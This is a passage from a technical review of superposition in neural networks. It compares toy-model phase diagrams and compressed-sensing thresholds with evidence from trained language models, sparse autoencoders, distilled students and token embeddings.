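Sparse Gaussian features never cross this threshold. To have variance one, their nonzero values must have variance 1/p, which gives a = √(2p/π), and this is below √(2/π) for every p below 1. At p = 1 the arrangements tie, because rotating independent Gaussian features does not change their distribution. Making the features sparser concentrates their variance in rare, large values, and a sign doesn't record how large they are. A mixture of many features still looks Gaussian, so its loss does not change.

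Kögler and colleagues also proved that gradient descent does not exploit the sparsity of sparse Gaussian features. When n is large and m/n is fixed, training on them follows the same path and reaches the same loss as training on ordinary Gaussian features. For other distributions, they have only experimental evidence that training finds the better of the two arrangements. In their tests on sparse ±1 features with n = m = 200, the losses matched the formulas on both sides of p = 0.64. The encoder looked like a random rotation at p = 0.3, while each hidden activation represented one feature at p = 0.7.

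This experiment has as many hidden activations (m) as features (n), and a rotation keeps the features' directions orthogonal. Every feature therefore has capacity 1 in both arrangements, and the switch changes only which neurons respond to it. When m is smaller than n, the same switch is between an arrangement that dedicates a dimension to each of m features and drops the rest, and one that superposes all n features with an average capacity of m/n.

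For ±1 features, the two losses are 1 − pm/n and 1 − (2/π)m/n. Their slopes with respect to p differ where they cross, so the switch is first-order even though the Gaussian approximation requires many features.

Stopping training too early could still give the wrong threshold, because mixing would appear best at values of p where keeping separate features has a lower loss. At p = 0.8, the loss first fell quickly to about 0.36, the value for mixing, and stayed there before falling to the optimum of 0.2. This plateau grew longer as p approached the threshold from above.

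The threshold also depends on the decoder. When Kögler and colleagues added a nonlinear function to the output, the switch moved to p ≈ 0.67. Such a function can use the fact that many features are exactly zero, which lowers the loss of the mixed arrangement, including for sparse Gaussian features.

### Other assumptions about which features are represented

The calculation of m* lets the number of represented features vary. In other calculations for large networks, the represented set is fixed in advance or chosen to prove a bound.

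Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved a ReLU autoencoder with separate matrices for compressing and expanding the input. They assumed that a large network treats equally important and equally frequent features alike. Every output then has the same response to its own feature, the same bias and the same variance of crosstalk, and only these three numbers affect the loss. The response and bias can be chosen freely, but the variance of the crosstalk has a minimum similar to the one from the Welch bound.

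"The Persian Rug" checks its solution using weights built by hand from a matrix with orthogonal rows and entries of +1 and −1. The weights form a pattern resembling a Persian rug, but the loss depends only on their overall statistics. Optimising the two free numbers gave essentially the same loss as in trained networks.

For feature values between 0 and 1, the loss per feature is about p/3 when m/n is far below p. When m/n is well above p but still small, the loss is of order p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the loss that *Emergent phases of superposition* derives for full representation. Cowsik and colleagues also show that replacing the ReLU with any other function applied separately to each output would reduce the loss by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithms. The remaining error comes mainly from estimating the values of active features, because crosstalk destroys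 some of that information.

The results for narrow networks are harder to reconcile. Cowsik and colleagues found that the differences between features shrank across their whole range of settings as n grew, whereas *Emergent phases of superposition* found two clearly separate groups at n = 10,000. It is hard to settle this disagreement by comparing losses, because treating all features alike in a very narrow network gives almost the same loss as dropping them all.

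Separate matrices might allow a more symmetric solution than tied ones. The stopping rule may also matter. Cowsik and colleagues stopped training when the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100, which could end a run on a plateau. Training both architectures at the same narrow widths and with the same stopping rule would test these explanations.

The June 2026 analysis by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner gives upper bounds on how much the network can reduce the loss. These bounds hold for every W, so they make no assumption about which features are represented. To show how close a network can get to the bounds, the proof constructs one that represents k features and gives all the others zero vectors. With the cube as the activation function, k is m³ when p is below 1/m³, and approximately m/p^(2/3) when p is larger.

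With 10 dimensions, for example, the construction represents 1,000 features at p = 0.001, 250 at p = 0.008 and 40 at p = 0.125. It represents fewer features as they become denser, as the ReLU model does below its critical width. But the proof does not show that the best network drops features in the same way. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that gradient descent would find such highly structured weights.

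### Recovery thresholds in compressed sensing

The expression E log(n/E) appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements. Suppose that k of the vector's n entries are nonzero and that the measurements are m random weighted sums of the entries. A standard method chooses the vector consistent with the measurements whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This method perfectly recovers the original vector if m is large enough, but fails abruptly when m drops below a threshold of order k log(n/k).

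The hidden activations Wx are also m weighted sums of a sparse vector, which explains the resemblance to m*. But the autoencoder has only one ReLU layer to recover the vector and can't search for the best explanation of its activations. As Cowsik and colleagues point out, such a search can reach zero error where the ReLU network can't. The loss above m* therefore falls gradually, as 1/m. Below m*, compressed sensing uses fixed measurements and fails to recover the vector, while a trained autoencoder can drop some features to reduce the crosstalk on the others.

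In a closer comparison, Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the single layer but fix the feature vectors in W, so the network can't drop any. They ask when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) has nonzero outputs for exactly the active features, which take the value 1. This condition is stricter than a low average error because a single false output counts as a failure.

The result depends on whether the active features are random. If they are, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. One layer then identifies the active features with high probability if their expected number is well below m/log n and the vectors are evenly spread with small overlaps.

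If recovery must work for every possible set of active features, the overlaps may all push an output in the same direction, so the limit on the number of active features is only of order √m. For example, 50 unit vectors in 25 dimensions can have overlaps that are all +1/7 or −1/7. The theorem then guarantees recovery of any set of up to three active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show a set of six that the network recovers because its overlaps happen to cancel enough.

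For random feature vectors, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive exact constants for large networks. Every feature again has a vector, and exactly k of the n features are active. Crosstalk then has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). With 50 active features out of 10,000, the largest of the 9,950 inactive readings is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, and the smallest active reading is about 2.1 below one. A threshold can separate them only if these distances fit between zero and one, so

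m > 50 × (3.7 + 2.1)² ≈ 1,700.

The required width therefore depends strongly on what counts as success, even for the same 50 active features:

| Requirement | Approximate width |
|---|---|
| Representing every feature gives the lowest average squared error (predicted m*) | 265 |
| One layer identifies all active features on a typical input, with random vectors | 1,700 |
| One layer identifies every possible set of up to 50 active features, with overlaps of equal size | 5,000 |

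The last value comes from the formula by Ivanitskiy and colleagues and assumes that a suitable set of vectors exists for this many features and dimensions. Just above its critical width, a network that represents every feature is therefore far too narrow to identify the active ones reliably. It represents every feature because doing so lowers the average error, although many individual outputs are still wrong.

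The constant can vary even for a single task. Li and colleagues also consider networks that must determine, for every pair of features, whether both are active. When log k is negligible compared with log n, the threshold is 2, 4, 8 or 16 times k log n. It is lower if the network can use the best bias instead of a fixed midpoint, and lower if all outputs only have to be correct with probability approaching one than if the expected number of errors must approach zero. The requirement on expected errors is stricter because pairs share features, so an unusual draw of the feature vectors or the input can cause many errors at once.

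## Evidence from larger trained networks

In all the models described so far, researchers chose the features and set each one's frequency and importance. To test for phase changes directly in a network trained on text or images, researchers would need to identify features independently of the network and know their frequency and importance. They would also need a series of networks that differ only in width or in the frequency of one feature, and would have to measure that feature's vector in each one.

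Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for what a trained network's features are. A feature's importance is also hard to measure, because it depends on how much the loss would rise without the feature, which in turn depends on everything else the network represents. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether anyone can estimate importance and sparsity in real models, but suggest training models of different sizes and inferring both from the results. This takes a lot of compute, and widening a network also adds parameters and may change which features it learns.

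Evidence weaker than a direct observation of a transition can still provide some support. Researchers observe a transition directly when they vary one quantity and see known features switch from one outcome to another. A finding that the toy models predict but other explanations also fit is only a consistent pattern. A resemblance without a matching measurement is an analogy.

### Facts that a language model learns or ignores

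The experiment closest to a direct test treats facts as the features. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies. Each biography gives an invented person five attributes, such as a birth date and a university. Because the biographies were synthetic, the researchers knew every fact in them and how often it occurred. They counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence about it exactly.

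Varying either the share of biographies in the training data or the size of the model, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, abruptly changed how many facts the model memorised. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. At a fixed share, small models memorised almost nothing, while models above a certain size memorised most of the facts.

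The loss on the biographies also showed the transition, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain it. Longer training did not remove it either. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters still memorised almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

To change only how often each fact occurred, Gu and colleagues kept a random subset of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated those more often, holding their total share of the training data constant. When they kept 56.25%, the model memorised about 40% of all the facts, or 71% of the ones it saw. When they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared 10% less often and the model again memorised almost nothing.

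Their explanation resembles the marginal-value argument of Scherlis and colleagues, with capacity measured in bits instead of dimensions. Every bit used for equally frequent facts is worth the same, while bits used for web text have diminishing returns. The best model therefore uses all its capacity for web text until another bit there would be worth no more than a bit used for facts. It then uses any further capacity for facts until it has stored them all.

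Under the assumptions of Gu and colleagues, the best allocation usually changes continuously, although they describe the change as discontinuous. If the web loss is a power law in model size, the stored share of the facts rises steadily from 0 to 1 as capacity grows by an amount equal to the total information in the facts. In the terms used for the toy models, this is a continuous transition with a steep ramp.

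The measurements can't rule out such a ramp. With the fitted exponent, making each fact 10% more frequent moves up to 8% of the model's capacity from web text to facts. The paper cites earlier work that found language models store about two bits per parameter, so 8% of a 410-million-parameter model is about 65 million bits, or 90 bits for each of the 720,000 biographies kept. Storing five attributes with a thousand possible values each would take only 50 bits, so the whole ramp could lie between the two settings.

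The theory also predicts how frequent a fact must be for a model to learn it. In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and recorded the threshold frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. The threshold was proportional to model size to the power −1.15, compared with a predicted −1.28, so doubling the model size lowered it by slightly more than half.

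A similar trend appears in existing Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models when Wikipedia page views are used as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs in training data. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody controlled what those models were trained on.

The biography experiments directly show a transition in what a trained network stores as fact frequency and model size vary. They do not show a phase change among feature vectors, because Gu and colleagues measured recall and not the geometry of those vectors. A fact that the model can't recall is like a dropped feature, but one that it can recall might be dedicated or superposed, or might not correspond to a single direction.

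### Concept frequency and sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for features in activations. This is a separate network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input. It learns many directions and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them, because training penalises the total activation of its hidden units. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

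Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared each concept's frequency in text with whether an autoencoder had a feature for it.

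Frequent concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have one was similar in all four categories. It was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens:

| Features in the autoencoder | Share that never activated | Live features | Approximate threshold |
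|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The position of this threshold must come from the autoencoders, even though the threshold looks like the boundary between represented and dropped features. It moved by a factor of about 12 across the three autoencoders, although all of them read the same activations from Claude 3 Sonnet.

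Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

The transition was also gradual. When Templeton and colleagues divided the frequencies by each autoencoder's threshold, the three curves nearly coincided in a smooth S-shape. They could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the language model's training data or only in the autoencoder's, because the two datasets were very similar. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the autoencoder's data fixed and changing how often a concept occurs in the language model's training data.

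*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows how far the features a sparse autoencoder finds can differ from the true ones. The study generated data from 256 known features with random directions in 64 dimensions. In the basic version, about eight features were active at a time. In other versions, some "child" features could be active only when a particular "parent" feature was also active. Theory for two features suggests that an autoencoder should then merge the parent and child into a joint direction.

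The experiment was meant to map when sparse autoencoders recover features and when they merge them, depending on the share of nested features, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the number of hidden units. In 200 training runs across ten settings, no autoencoder recovered all the features or merged any pair. Their reconstruction error was roughly a thousandth of the signal or less, but at each setting, on average, at most 3.6% of the true features had their own closely matching direction. The autoencoders also used 10 to 28 times as many active units as there were active features.

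Doubling the length of training at one setting barely changed this. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method, covering all 165 planned settings, also produced no recoveries or merges. Plascencia concludes that a phase diagram of trained sparse autoencoders can differ fundamentally from one of theoretical optima. The same distinction arises for the toy models.

Every feature in this data had a vector of length 1, so none had been dropped. Yet inferring dropped features from the autoencoder's list would have led to the conclusion that nearly all of them were missing. The study covers only one set of feature directions and the plainest type of sparse autoencoder, and newer types may recover more. It still shows that a feature's absence from the list is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it. The frequency threshold in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is therefore only an analogy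 for what happens in the language model itself.

### Students narrower than their teacher

Another approach is to vary a network's width and look for the loss from dropped features. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, did this with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Students often stop improving at a nonzero loss, called a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to teacher features that do not fit into the student.

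Their teacher was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate the number of features, n, and the average number active at once, E. According to their formula, a student of width m can hold m/(p log(1/p)) features, where p = E/n, and it drops the least important ones first. At the middle layer, n = 28,665 and E = 218, so by this formula a student needs a width of about 1,065 to hold all the features.

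*Emergent phases of superposition* derives the same formula, E log(n/E), for the critical width of a toy model. In small toy autoencoders, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured floors at 0.93 but were usually too high.

Sarkar and Deka then trained five students with the teacher's depth. The last column gives the average difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions, measured as a KL divergence in nats per token:

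| Student width | Features that should fit | Predicted loss from dropped features | Measured floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The predicted and measured losses are in different units, so Sarkar and Deka fitted a straight line between them: measured loss = 8.97 × predicted loss + 0.623, with R² = 0.993. This is weak support for the prediction because the line has two parameters fitted to only five points. A smooth power law in the width m, 11.6 m^(−0.47) + 0.13, assumes neither features nor a critical width and fits slightly better (R² = 0.998), though it has three fitted parameters.

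The two curves differ most beyond the predicted critical width of 1,065. The straight line predicts no improvement in wider students, while the power law predicts a floor of about 0.45 at a width of 2,048. Every student was narrower than the critical width, so the experiment could not show a transition there. Just below it, the measurements fit the power law better. Between widths 768 and 1,024, the floor fell by 0.066, about five times as much as the straight line predicts.

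The widest student's loss is also a problem for the explanation. This student has the same architecture as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would give a loss of zero, but its loss floor was 0.586. Sarkar and Deka treat this as an architectural baseline shared by all widths. Incomplete training is a more natural explanation. The students were trained on about 490 million tokens, far fewer than the teacher, and 10,000 further steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by another 2.8%. If the effect of incomplete training varies with width, it also distorts the differences between students.

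The critical width depends on the sparse autoencoder. A stronger sparsity penalty that left 100 active features instead of 218 would lower it from 1,065 to about 570, less than the widths of two of the students. The paper also gives two values of E for an earlier layer, 235 in a table and about 7,400 in the text. The larger value would put that layer's critical width above 10,000.

Data from Plascencia show that such an estimate can be very misleading. With eight of 256 features active on average, the formula gives a critical width of 28, so the features should fit comfortably in 64 dimensions. In one setting without nesting, the trained autoencoder had about 123 active units. Using that number for E gives a critical width of 90, which wrongly implies that 64 dimensions are too few. The formula is only a rough guide for so few features, but most of the discrepancy comes from overestimating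 E.

To look for lost information more directly, Sarkar and Deka also trained simple classifiers on the activations to detect six properties of a text, such as whether it was in French or contained code. By their formula, the narrowest student had dropped 88% of the teacher's features. But classifier accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average, and was sometimes higher. They suggest that hundreds of features support each broad property, so enough survive.

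That is possible, but it means that nobody has yet seen a particular feature disappear from a student. Loss falls consistently as width increases, but this is weak evidence because narrower students also have far fewer parameters (18 million at the smallest width and 405 million at the largest). The decisive experiment, which Sarkar and Deka leave to future work, is to check whether individual features drop out in the predicted order. Students wider than 1,065 would also test the boundary.

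### Token vectors in open language models

The tokens in a language model's vocabulary are one set of known features with known frequencies. The last layer has a vector for each token, and the model scores each candidate next token by the inner product of its vector with the final activations. There are often more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so some vectors must overlap if every token has a nonzero vector.

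*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* compares these vectors with a toy model in which weight decay controls how many features the network represents. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every vector slightly at each training step. The researchers also used negative weight decay, which pushes the length of every vector towards 1. They trained ReLU autoencoders with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 hidden dimensions, and counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2.

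With strong weight decay, the networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest, while with negative weight decay they represented nearly all the features. The fraction of features represented changed smoothly between these extremes, although the lengths of individual vectors clustered near 0 and 1. Weight decay therefore moves the boundary between represented and dropped features even when the data and width stay the same.

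The loss behaves differently on the two sides, as it does around the critical width. When dropped features cause most of the loss, how fast it falls with width depends on how quickly frequency drops from common to rare features. If the ith most frequent feature has a probability proportional to i^(−1.2), doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13%. When all features are represented, doubling the width roughly halves the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions.

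The researchers then measured the output vectors of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters. No token in any model had a zero vector. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, as it would be with full representation. The size-dependent part of the loss fell approximately as m^(−0.91). Token frequencies in these models' data are nearly proportional to 1/i, so the loss would fall much more slowly if dropped tokens caused most of it.

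These results fit full representation, but each has another explanation. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this value does not show that training arranged the vectors. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and depth can lower the loss too.

Nonzero length is also weaker evidence here than in an autoencoder. An autoencoder can output a feature's mean even if the feature's vector is zero, but a language model without output biases gives a token with a zero vector a score of zero in every context. A negative score helps make a rare token unlikely, and it requires a nonzero vector. A token could therefore have a long vector even if the model had learned only that it is rare. The researchers suggest that this type of loss may explain why language models represent every token without negative weight decay.

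The measurements are direct but show no transition, because every model appears to be on the same side of the boundary. The consistent pattern supports full representation of tokens, but it provides little evidence about the concepts in a model's middle layers, which are probably more numerous than tokens and often rarer. Training language models that differ only in weight decay would test whether the toy model's boundary exists in them.

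### Neurons with mixed responses

Elhage and colleagues used more indirect evidence to argue that their toy models resemble real networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of neurons that respond to several unrelated things rises with depth. They suggested that later layers detect rarer, more specific things, such as a floppy ear instead of an edge. In the toy models, rarer features are more likely to be superposed.

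"Toy Models of Superposition" reports that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models often have extremely mixed responses. That layer may have to distinguish many uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each use is rare. Networks also often contain neurons with a single meaning next to neurons with several, as the paper's absolute-value model did at intermediate sparsities.

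Nobody measured how rare the features were in these examples. Mixed responses are most common late in the image classifier and early in the language models, and rarity explains both patterns only because Elhage and colleagues assume a different pattern of rarity in each network. Mixed responses can also occur without superposition. The observations are consistent with more superposition of rarer features, but they are not direct evidence of a phase change, because a gradual increase in overlap would produce the same neurons.

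Later work replaces judgements about neurons with a number for each layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder on the layer and calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i),

which equals k if k features have equal shares. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In toy models, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined, which agrees with the earlier impression of mixed neurons there.

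The measure can't show which features a network has dropped. If a layer has eight equally active features and loses one, F falls from 8 to 7. But F is also about 7 if all eight remain and four are three times as active as the other four. An abrupt change in F could therefore come from a change in how active the features are. Any errors in the sparse autoencoder also affect the measure.

Bereska and colleagues found a sharp fall in their measure during grokking, when a network that has already fitted its training examples suddenly begins to give correct answers on new ones. This transition happens over training time, with the data and width fixed, so it is only an analogy for the phase diagrams, which show how solutions differ between settings.

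Their experiments with adversarial training come closer to varying a network's capacity. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, training against adversarial examples reduced superposition. In larger image classifiers, it raised the effective number of features when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and lowered the number when the task was complex or capacity was limited. This reversal was measured in trained networks, but as an average over a layer, and nobody has yet traced it to individual features crossing a phase boundary.
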